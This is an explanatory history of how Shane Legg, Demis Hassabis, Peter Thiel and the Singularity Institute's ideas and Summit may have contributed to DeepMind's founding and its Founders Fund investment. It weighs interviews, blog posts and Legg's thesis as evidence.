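# Did early AI safety advocacy and the Singularity movement help bring about DeepMind and its first investment from Founders Fund?

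## The people, the organisations and the question

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, an in-house research team, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The company built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It now develops Google's Gemini models.

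DeepMind's first large investor was Founders Fund, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. By 2010, Peter Thiel, the firm's best-known partner, had been giving money for more than four years to the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that wrote and campaigned about machines smarter than people. The Institute ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, and Hassabis and Legg met Thiel around the time of the August 2010 Summit. The question is how far the people who were promoting such machines, or warning against them, caused the founding of DeepMind and the first investment in it.

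Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had designed computer games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2009. He ran DeepMind until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He remains chairman and has become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Bonk 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). Legg, a New Zealander, had written a doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Suleyman, who had left Oxford without a degree, later ran DeepMind's applied work and now heads Microsoft AI.

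On the American side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute at the age of 20. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and author who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Peter Thiel and Luke Nosek both made their first fortunes as co-founders of the payments company PayPal. They started Founders Fund with Ken Howery in 2005.

### AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity

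Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks people can. A chess program that can beat any human still falls far short of AGI, because it cannot do other tasks, such as reading a letter. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

An argument connects the two ideas. *Timeline of AI safety* credits it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote it down in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and machines would soon far surpass human abilities. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

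The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make technical change too fast to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduced the Institute's explanation of the word, which was that forecasts break down once the future contains minds smarter than ours, just as physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil used the word more broadly, for the high point of a long exponential trend in technology, and expected it in about 2045.

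Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are easy to confuse. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes how its writer interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, mistakenly assuming that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple, and how the interview went badly. Kurzweil was very optimistic about smarter machines, but by 2008 Yudkowsky thought they would kill everybody unless their designers first solved a problem that nobody had solved.

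In the 2000s, researchers who spoke openly of building AGI risked their careers. Scientists had promised machines with human abilities since the 1950s, and funders had more than once lost patience when the scientists failed to deliver. Most AI researchers had moved to narrow problems where they could measure progress, such as recognising speech or handwriting. Even in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), a manifesto for building superhuman AI, Yudkowsky called the attempt to replace human experts "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI", a promise that had attracted venture capitalists and failed.

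Discussion of the Singularity went on mostly outside universities, on mailing lists, in popular books and at events that the Institute organised, and participants varied in credibility. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a creationist who had a funded project to build AGI, and mentioned others who had raised venture capital by promising returns in five years. An academic who used the same vocabulary risked looking like one of them. Inside these circles, however, people were under pressure to start building AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code lost standing at once, and that others expected at least a start-up waiting for funding.

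So few people were willing to discuss AGI seriously, let alone fund it, that a small movement could matter a great deal to somebody who wanted to build it. But for the same reason, almost anybody with that ambition would have come across the movement sooner or later, whether or not it had shaped the ambition. Proof that a founder read the mailing lists or went to a Summit therefore shows contact with the movement, but is not enough to show that the movement influenced them.

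### How the Singularity Institute changed its aim

The Institute was founded to build AI quickly. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky posted his *Plan* to three mailing lists, proposing a non-profit to fund and coordinate the work. The goal was a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005.

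Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a superintelligence to exist first, with the power to prevent this. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought his side should oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them. He looked to private foundations for money at the start and later to "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley". He founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July.

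The Institute wrote about safety from early on. Its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the Institute took that name in 2013). "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's technical term for benevolent, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that he thought would make a machine benevolent. He had noticed the safety problem but had not concluded that building such a machine should wait.

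Yudkowsky dated that conclusion to late 2002. He decided that his 1997 designs, if they had worked at all, would have killed him and everybody else, and that good arguments for taking the risk would have made no difference. He resolved to go no further until he knew positively that it was safe. This account comes from an essay he wrote six years later to make a моral point, so the change may have been less clear-cut than the date suggests. The Singularity Institute's later papers are consistent with his account. In May 2007 it restated its purpose as developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI, and in its 2011 strategic plan it compared the precautions it wanted with the extra safety measures that engineers design into a bridge.

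The Institute changed its position more slowly than its founder. Years after Yudkowsky had changed his mind, one page of its website still gave the mission as accelerating the Singularity. When a reader asked about this, the Institute replied that the sentence was out of date. In September 2007 it appointed Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI himself, as director of research, and the next year it supported the start of OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that he directed. Outsiders noticed the tension. In the comments under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a notice of the first Summit, one reader asked why people who dreaded the Singularity put so much effort into hastening it. The reader recognised the usual answer, that a careful group should reach it before a careless one, but did not find it convincing.

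This report therefore distinguishes the Singularity movement from AI safety advocacy. The Singularity movement means the writers, donors, mailing lists and events of about 1995 to 2012 that promoted or prepared for the Singularity. AI safety advocacy means public argument that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that its builders must make it safe first. The same people often did both. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel among the main funders of early safety work and notes how closely that work was tied to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Yudkowsky belonged to the movement and was also a safety advocate after 2002, while Kurzweil belonged to the movement but did hardly any safety advocacy. The distinction matters because a founder excited by Kurzweil's forecasts and one alarmed by Yudkowsky's warnings would both have been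 influenced by the movement, but for nearly opposite reasons.

Two years before DeepMind was founded, Legg knew the safety argument well but rejected the order of work that Yudkowsky drew from it. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay of September 2008, Legg described the Institute's plan as he understood it, which was to find an extremely robust solution to the problem of friendliness and only then build a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful group was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky answered that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", so friendliness could not be added later as a separate part.

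### Four links and three strengths of claim

"Did the movement help bring about DeepMind?" is really several questions. They follow the path by which any influence would have had to travel:

1. Ideas reaching Legg. Did the movement's writings give him the aim of building AGI, or his views on when it would come and how dangerous it would be?
2. Ideas reaching Hassabis. Did he take anything that mattered from the movement, directly or through Legg, or did he already have his plan from elsewhere?
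3. The introduction to Thiel. Did the founders need the Summit, or people from the Institute, to get a hearing from him?
4. The decision to invest. Did Thiel and his partners put in money because of beliefs that they shared with the movement, or for reasons that would have satisfied any venture investor?

Legg and Hassabis's beliefs bear mainly on the founding of DeepMind, while the introduction to Thiel and the decision to invest bear mainly on the funding. One can consistently hold that Hassabis would have started an AGI company without ever hearing of Yudkowsky and that he would never have had Thiel's money without the Summit.

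For each link, to claim that a person or event had an influence is to claim that things would have gone differently without them. Such claims vary in strength. Suppose that Anna tells her neighbour Ben about an empty shop, and Ben opens a bakery in it. If Ben had never thought of baking for a living until he saw the shop, and would otherwise have kept his office job, Anna's tip was necessary. If he was already looking at premises and would have found some by the spring, her tip brought the bakery forward by a few months. If he was about to sign for another shop on the same day, but this one had a wood-fired oven and so he sells pizza as well as bread, her tip changed the character of the business without affecting whether or when it opened.

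In all these cases, people who tell the story afterwards will say that Ben got his start from Anna. Much of the evidence about DeepMind has this form. The introduction to Thiel is one example. If the Summit was necessary, nobody would have funded the company without it. If it brought the funding forward, the founders would have reached Thiel or another backer later. If it changed the character of the funding, the founders could have raised money just as soon from other investors, but those investors would have cared less about AGI and pressed for a product.

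Necessity is the hardest of these to show, because it means ruling out every other route to the same result. The movement as a whole could have been necessary even if the founders could have managed without any single one of its contributions, because a world without the movement lacks the ideas, the conference and the donors' interest all at once. Even a delay can matter. Google started Google Brain in 2011, and a DeepMind that opened two or three years later than it did would have had to compete with it for researchers from the start.

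### Timeline, 2000 to January 2014

Most of the dates for the Institute and its Summits come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. DeepMind's founders met Thiel in 2010, before they had incorporated the company, so the search for money was part of the founding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky posts *The Plan to Singularity* |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
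| 15 June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* |
| Late 2002 | Yudkowsky decides, by his later account, that building must wait for safety |
| February 2005 | The Institute moves from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*; Thiel, Howery and Nosek start Founders Fund |
| December 2005 | Thiel begins to match other people's donations to the Institute |
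| 13 February 2006 | Thiel joins the Institute's board of advisors |
| 13 May 2006 | The first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford University |
| May 2007 | The Institute puts the word "safe" into its statement of purpose |
| 2008 | Legg completes his thesis and, in the autumn, disputes Yudkowsky's plan online |
| 2009 | Hassabis completes his doctorate |
| 14–15 August 2010 | The Summit takes place in San Francisco; Hassabis and Legg meet Thiel that month |
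| 15 November 2010 | Usual founding date of DeepMind, a few weeks after its incorporation |
| Late 2010 onwards | DeepMind raises its series A, the first formal round of investment, with Founders Fund as its first large investor |
| 2011 | Google starts Google Brain |
| 6 December 2012 | Singularity University, a separate organisation, announces that it has acquired the Summit |
| 30 January 2013 | The Institute renames itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
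| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |

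## Shane Legg's writings and recollections

Legg has left more evidence of contact with the Singularity movement than DeepMind's other two founders. His thesis, blog, comments on other people's essays and a few interviews record what he thought between about 2007 and 2011. For the years around 2000, when he settled on AGI as his aim, nearly all the evidence comes from later interviews, some given more than twenty years afterward.

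### Kurzweil's book and the forecast of 2028

Legg told TIME, for a profile published in 2023, that he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) while working as a software engineer and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. According to the profile, he took this seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland. He then moved to University College London, where he met Hassabis in 2009. If this account is right, Kurzweil's book started the sequence of events that led Legg to DeepMind.

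Legg set out the reasoning in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, a rebroadcast of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has five steps:

1. Computing power will grow exponentially for at least a few decades. (Something that doubles every two years grows about 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty.)
2. The quantity of data in the world will grow exponentially over the same period.
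3. Some learning algorithms are scalable, which means that they keep improving as people give them more computing power and data. As both become plentiful, a scalable algorithm becomes more valuable, so more people look for one and somebody probably finds it.
4. The three then reinforce one another. A better algorithm makes computers and data more useful, which attracts investment in all of them.
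5. On these trends, researchers in the 2020s will be able to train a machine on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Big advances should follow, and eventually AGI.

Legg credited Kurzweil with the first two steps and described the rest as his own reasoning. The third step is the weakest, because growth in computing power gives people a reason to look for a scalable algorithm but does not guarantee that they will find one. Legg knew this before DeepMind existed. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and projected that it would reach 10^20 calculations per second before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

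The same post is the best check on Legg's later recollections, and it differs from them slightly. He wrote that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In 2009 he had tried to be more precise, and found that 2025 was still the single most likely year but that the average over all the years he thought possible was 2028, because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled it up. So he seems to have arrived at 2028 only in 2009, after predicting 2025 since about the time of Kurzweil's book. The 2028 figure was also an average, not the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the 50% point normally falls a little before the average.

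By 2011 Legg was forecasting a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he has kept to that estimate. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* applies the forecast to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

| Date | Legg's forecast for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| December 2009, on his blog | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
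| 2011, in an interview on the forum LessWrong | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 2023, to TIME and to Patel | 50% by 2028 |
| Later, in an interview reported by The Decoder | 50% by 2028 for minimal AGI, with full AGI three to six years after that |

Between 2009 and 2011, the late end of Legg's range moved by well over a decade, but his central date did not change. In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk, had objected that anyone so confident of a narrow range needed to explain why other experts disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who strongly disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

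It is unclear when Legg read the book. He told Patel that he formed his beliefs in about 2001, but the phrase "the last 10 years", written at the end of 2009, suggests 1999 or 2000. His memory is the only evidence of when he read it and how it affected him. But the blog post does show that he claimed a ten-year-old forecast of this kind before he was well known and before the forecast looked good.

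It also shows that Legg did not accept all of Kurzweil's claims. Kurzweil held that the growth of computing power was "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate was itself increasing. Legg wrote that he had always been a bit sceptical of this, and although his own data now offered some support, he did not expect it to last. He also recalled people telling him in 1990 that supercomputers could not keep up their exponential growth for another decade. If he was already having that argument in 1990, Kurzweil strengthened a belief about computing power that Legg had held for years.

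Legg had also been studying general learning for some time. In the preface to his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he noted that parts of one chapter drew on a text he had written in 1997, two years before Kurzweil's book came out, about the American researcher Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction. Legg's interest in general intelligence therefore did not come from Kurzweil, though Kurzweil may well have given him a date for when machines might achieve it, and therefore a reason to act.

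Legg also had a more ordinary reason to go back to university. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, he told Despres that he had spent two and a half years as a database programmer after his master's degree and had learned that regular office work was "totally and absolutely not for me". The interview is undated but probably took place in 2008 or 2009, since Legg mentions the finished thesis and treats the 2010s as the next decade.

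### Webmind, the term "AGI" and Yudkowsky's talk

Legg also worked for Ben Goertzel, whom the Singularity Institute later appointed director of research. Goertzel's New York company, Webmind, was trying to build a general thinking machine, which very few employers would have paid a programmer to work on. The company failed in 2001.

It is hard to judge how much the job changed Legg. He did not mention it when Patel asked how he had arrived at his forecast, and TIME mentions Goertzel only as his former boss. The order of events is also uncertain. If Legg joined Webmind before he read Kurzweil, he had already chosen to work on a thinking machine when he came across Kurzweil's forecast of when to expect one. If he read the book first, it may have led him to Goertzel. He read it while working as a software engineer, possibly at Webmind.

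The clearest result of Legg and Goertzel's acquaintance is the term "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, according to TIME. Legg came up with it independently in 2002, and he and Goertzel made it popular. The term distinguished their goal from the narrow problems that most AI researchers had turned to.

In his 2008 thesis, Legg wrote of "a community" interested in AGI, though many researchers preferred not to be seen as part of it. In the comments on his December 2009 post, he wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and kept the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would take them for cranks. He also said that he did not read the AGI mailing list. Legg influenced the movement as well as being influenced by it, because he supplied the term "AGI", which its members, and later the whole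 industry, used for their goal.

Some people trace Legg's interest in AGI to Yudkowsky instead. In a later forum discussion, a commenter wrote that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 had introduced Legg to the idea, but the commenter was repeating another writer's summary of an article, so the claim is several steps removed from Legg. When Patel asked Legg how he had come to expect AGI in the 2020s, he named Kurzweil's book. Neither TIME's profile nor the acknowledgements in Legg's thesis mention Yudkowsky, though the acknowledgements also leave out Kurzweil and Goertzel and deal mainly with help on the thesis itself.

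Legg may still have heard the talk and found it striking, but given the 1997 text, it could hardly have introduced him to the study of general intelligence. It also could not have included the warning Yudkowsky is now known for, because by his own account he was still trying to hasten superintelligence until late 2002. If the talk influenced Legg at all, it encouraged him to build AGI, which would make it an influence of the Singularity movement and not of AI safety advocacy.

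### The thesis under Hutter

Marcus Hutter's influence is much easier to document. Legg spent about four years as his doctoral student at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano in Switzerland. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the research, and Legg thanked it for backing work that many other funders would have refused. The most important part of his training was therefore publicly funded, with no money from the movement's donors.

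Hutter's work started from Solomonoff's theory of the 1960s, which describes an ideal way to predict what comes next in a sequence. The method uses every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. After 01010101, for example, a short program ("repeat 01") predicts another 0, while a program that predicts a 1 has to be longer because it contains an exception. Solomonoff proved that this method very quickly learns to predict any sequence whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

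In the late 1990s Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory of prediction to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict the outcome of each possible course of action, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward in the long run. Legg called it a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. Nobody can build it, because it needs unlimited computing power, and attempts to turn it into practical algorithms had produced what Legg called "a mere shadow" of the theory.

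Legg's own best-known contribution was to turn AIXI round. If the theory describes a perfectly intelligent agent, it should also provide a scale on which to measure every other agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence by experts, extracted what they had in common and put it into mathematical form. In words, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

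$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment, meaning any task or world that sends the agent observations and rewards. E is the set of all the environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, from 0 to 1.
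- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

Suppose only three environments exist, and their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. Real programs would be far longer. One agent plays perfect chess but can do nothing else, while another does fairly well at everything.

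| Environment | Length of program | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 bits | 0.250 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 0.031 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.031** | **0.244** |

The generalist scores nearly eight times as high, as the definition is meant to ensure. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the guessing game 5. The specialist would then score 0.250 and the generalist still 0.244, so the specialist would rank higher.

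Legg conceded this to Patel, describing the choice of language, or "reference machine", as a free parameter that he had never settled. He had since come to think that human abilities in a human sort of world were the natural standard. No program can compute K for every environment, so researchers can use the measure as a definition but cannot apply it directly as a test.

In the preface to his thesis, Legg wrote that the specific formulation of the measure was his own, and that it restated a ranking of agents Hutter had already defined. He also wrote that another chapter, on the mathematical limits of very general algorithms, was mostly his own work, and that in a third he derived a learning rule from Hutter's unpublished handwritten notes.

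The thesis ends with a discussion of the future of machine intelligence. In its last section, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", which is about three pages long, Legg argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity. He described the whole concluding chapter as his own work. By then he knew the Singularity Institute's ideas well enough to argue with them, so he need not have got the subject from Hutter.

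The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a counterpart of Yudkowsky's organisation, gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his thesis. The prize came too late to have caused the thesis, but it is firm evidence that people in the movement had noticed Legg about two years before he helped to found DeepMind. He wrote in the preface that few academics knew of AIXI, though it had "captured the imagination" of the AGI community. The movement gave a young researcher readers for work on a topic that most universities ignored.

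Several of Legg's colleagues from IDSIA later worked at DeepMind, including Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul and Alex Graves, whom he thanks in his acknowledgements. Hutter joined the company in 2019.

### The argument with Yudkowsky about safety

Legg agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI was dangerous, but in a comment on Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay he objected that a group that put friendliness first would probably lose the race to build it. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in getting there sooner unless Legg knew that his plan led somewhere good. Yudkowsky wrote that people building AGI kept telling him somebody else would win if he delayed, but did not understand even the basic problems he had already worked out.

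Legg held to his view in a second comment. He argued that the Institute was one small group among many around the world, and that it had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods for solving it. He concluded that it was unlikely to succeed before the others, and that if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

Yudkowsky thought an unsafe AGI would be a catastrophe whoever built it, so there was no value in winning the race with one. Legg thought the race would go ahead anyway, and that if a careful group lost, its safety work would count only if the leaders used it. Anyone who accepts Legg's view and also cares about safety has a reason to join the leaders or become one of them.

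He came close to drawing that conclusion in 2009. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, a later post on LessWrong (the forum Yudkowsky started), reproduces a passage from Legg's blog about how to pay for safe AGI. It seemed to him "from the outside" that the Institute trusted only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that relying on one effort meant almost certain failure.

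Legg proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company. It would back several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. Researchers would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team began to make serious progress. Everyone would then focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The post is the closest Legg came in writing to a plan for an AGI organisation before DeepMind, and he presented it as an alternative to the Singularity Institute. This is the best evidence that Yudkowsky affected what Legg did, if only by giving him something to argue against. DeepMind did not follow the plan closely, because it was a single company and not an investor in rival teams, but the order of work was similar. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group, but he also remembered making the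 first safety hire in about 2013, three years after the founding. He said that this person would agree only to part-time work for fear of harming his career.

Legg's public statements in these years were alarming by the standards of his profession. He ended a lecture in London in October 2009 with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, identified it as the climax of the talk. In the 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. When asked how likely badly made AI was to lead to human extinction, he said it depended on the definitions. He put the probability of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

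Legg's answer to the question that had divided him from Yudkowsky in 2008 had hardly changed by 2011. Asked whether researchers should prove AI friendly before they tried to build AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody could make a system safe without knowing how it would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". He also expected that the people who had built a human-level system would make it much more capable, after which the machine might improve itself. He thought nobody knew whether it would then do so very fast or hardly at all.

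Legg wanted much more funding for work on the risks but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few researchers took the prospect of AGI in their lifetimes seriously. He also saw a danger in persuading them, because if large companies or governments began to panic in secret, an arms race might follow.

This interview took place after DeepMind was founded, so it cannot show what led to the founding. The 2008 comments and the 2009 blog post are better evidence, and they agree with the interview. For anything before 2008, the only evidence is memory. Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind and had discussed it on and off with Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, whom he had known since about 2005. He did not say who had first made him worry.

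### Kurzweil, Goertzel, Hutter and Yudkowsky compared

Legg was working on Solomonoff's theory in 1997, before any of the four reached him and before the Singularity Institute or *The Age of Spiritual Machines* existed. Kurzweil and Goertzel reached him between about 1999 and 2001, though nobody has established which came first. Hutter followed by 2003. Yudkowsky may have reached him in 2000, but the earliest firm evidence of a serious exchange between them is from 2008.

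Kurzweil has the best claim to have changed the direction of Legg's life, because Legg links Kurzweil's book to his AGI forecast and TIME links the forecast to his doctorate. The claim rests on recollection, and the book was probably not necessary. Legg had already written about general prediction, disliked office work and believed in the growth of computing power, so he might well have gone back to university without it. Kurzweil more plausibly affected the timing. Expecting AGI in 2025 would have given Legg a reason to start a doctorate at about thirty and a company soon afterwards.

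The documents leave little doubt that Hutter changed what Legg could do and how he thought about the goal. The definition of intelligence as success across many environments gave Legg a concrete target. In 2011 Legg said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and apply what it learned in one game to others. DeepMind became known for a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen images.

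Goertzel's contribution is harder to separate from the others. He gave Legg paid work on a thinking machine and a circle of people who took the idea seriously, which probably confirmed an ambition Legg already had. Goertzel was both an AI researcher and a member of the Singularity movement, so his influence counts partly as the movement's.

The evidence suggests that Yudkowsky influenced how Legg argued about safety. Legg adopted the word "Friendliness" and took the Institute's plan seriously enough to write against it repeatedly. But he kept to his own order of work from 2008 to 2011, and the record doesn't show Yudkowsky persuading him to do anything he would not otherwise have done.

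By the end of 2009, the strongest new influence on Legg was neuroscience, a field outside the movement. He was then a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and his blog post that December is mostly about the brain. He had learned that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by comparing what it expected with what it got. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he took the discovery as a strong hint that they were wrong.

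Legg guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) or similar methods would be able to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. DeepMind's early research centered on combining reinforcement learning with deep networks. Legg named his supervisor Peter Dayan, the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as the people to read.

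## Demis Hassabis's account of why he started a company

When Legg met Hassabis at University College London in 2009, Hassabis had spent seven years running a games company that failed and then four years studying memory. He says that he had wanted to build AI since his teens. If that is right, he did not get the aim from anyone in the Singularity movement, and Legg gave him at most a partner, a vocabulary and a reason to hurry. But Hassabis made nearly all his statements about this after DeepMind had succeeded.

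### A plan from the age of sixteen

Hassabis gave a full version of the story in a magazine profile, *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018). He said he had followed a coordinated plan since he was about 16: "I always had a company like DeepMind in mind."

In this version, each stage of his life prepared him for the next. He learned chess at four, and studying his own games made him wonder what intelligence was and how his brain came up with moves. At eight he bought a computer with tournament winnings and began to program. He gave up serious chess at 12 or 13, when he was among the world's best players his age, because he did not want to spend his life on one game. At 16 he joined the games company Bullfrog, where he helped create *Theme Park*, a game about running an amusement park. He worked on a simple AI that made the game respond to how people played. The game sold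 15 million copies, and he said that its success showed him what he wanted to do.

Hassabis then took a degree in computer science at Cambridge to add theory to his practical skills, and founded a games studio to learn how to run a company. Finally, he did a doctorate in neuroscience to get ideas from outside computer science. He told Whipple that he had deliberately chosen areas of neuroscience that AI researchers had little idea how to use.

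Hassabis disliked the approach to AI taught at Cambridge, which was to write down human knowledge as logical rules from which a program could draw conclusions. He thought this could never work, because people do not understand their own knowledge well enough to write it all down. LGT, a private bank, reports that in 2015 he told a story about warning his friends during a lecture that the staff were "brainwashing" them. In his telling, the lecturer overheard and suggested that he stop coming. If the story is accurate, Hassabis had firm opinions about how to build intelligent machines by the time he graduated in 1997.

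He has repeated the main claim many times. In Acumen's *Mind over matter*, he said his career made sense in light of a "long-standing ambition" to create something like DeepMind. In the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), a telephone interview recorded just after he learned he had won the chemistry prize, he explained why he had worked on AI his "whole life".

### What he said before DeepMind existed

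All of those statements date from after DeepMind's founding. The German magazine GameStar published an interview with Hassabis in 2002, eight years before the founding, when he was 25 and running his studio, Elixir. He predicted that the biggest improvement in games would come from more believable and advanced AI, which would let designers create stories that changed as people played. Asked what he would make with unlimited time and money, he described a game that adapted itself to each player. He did not mention general AI or any use of AI outside games. Asked for his dream job outside the industry, he said he would play football for Liverpool.

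The GameStar interview is weak evidence against the teenage plan. Hassabis was promoting a game to people who bought games, and the questions were light-hearted (he claimed to keep experiments with life forms in his fridge). Even if he dreamed of building a thinking machine, he had little reason to say so there. The interview shows that he cared about AI years before he met Legg, but nothing in it supports the larger claim that he had the plan as a teenager.

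The story of Elixir is also more complicated in earlier accounts. MobyGames' *Demis Hassabis*, a biography written after the studio closed, when he was working on neuroscience, says he left his previous employer, Lionhead, after creative disputes. It adds that he stepped down as Elixir's chief executive in June 2003 to spend more time developing games. That is a little odd for somebody who wanted to learn how to run a company, though by then he had done the job for five years and his main game was very late.

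The game was *Republic: The Revolution*, in which Hassabis meant to simulate an entire country. He had promised about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and daily routine. The version released in August 2003 had a single city and a much smaller population, and reviewers were lukewarm. Elixir closed in 2005. Whipple writes that Hassabis had by then "learnt enough", which presents a commercial failure as completed training.

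Hassabis's next step is better evidence than anything he said. According to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*, he began a doctorate that same year under Eleanor Maguire, an expert on memory. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, also had trouble imagining new experiences. A general AI would need both memory and imagination, which the AI of the time mostly lacked. Someone who only wanted to make better games would hardly have spent four years on this. But someone who was simply curious about the mind might have done the same, so his choice of subject fits his account without proving it.

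Hassabis is the only witness to what he wanted at 16, so his account deserves some weight. But hindsight and self-interest could skew it without his being dishonest. People who have built an AI company tend to remember the parts of their youth that led towards it and forget the rest. Founders also benefit from telling such a story, because a lifelong mission appeals to recruits and investors.

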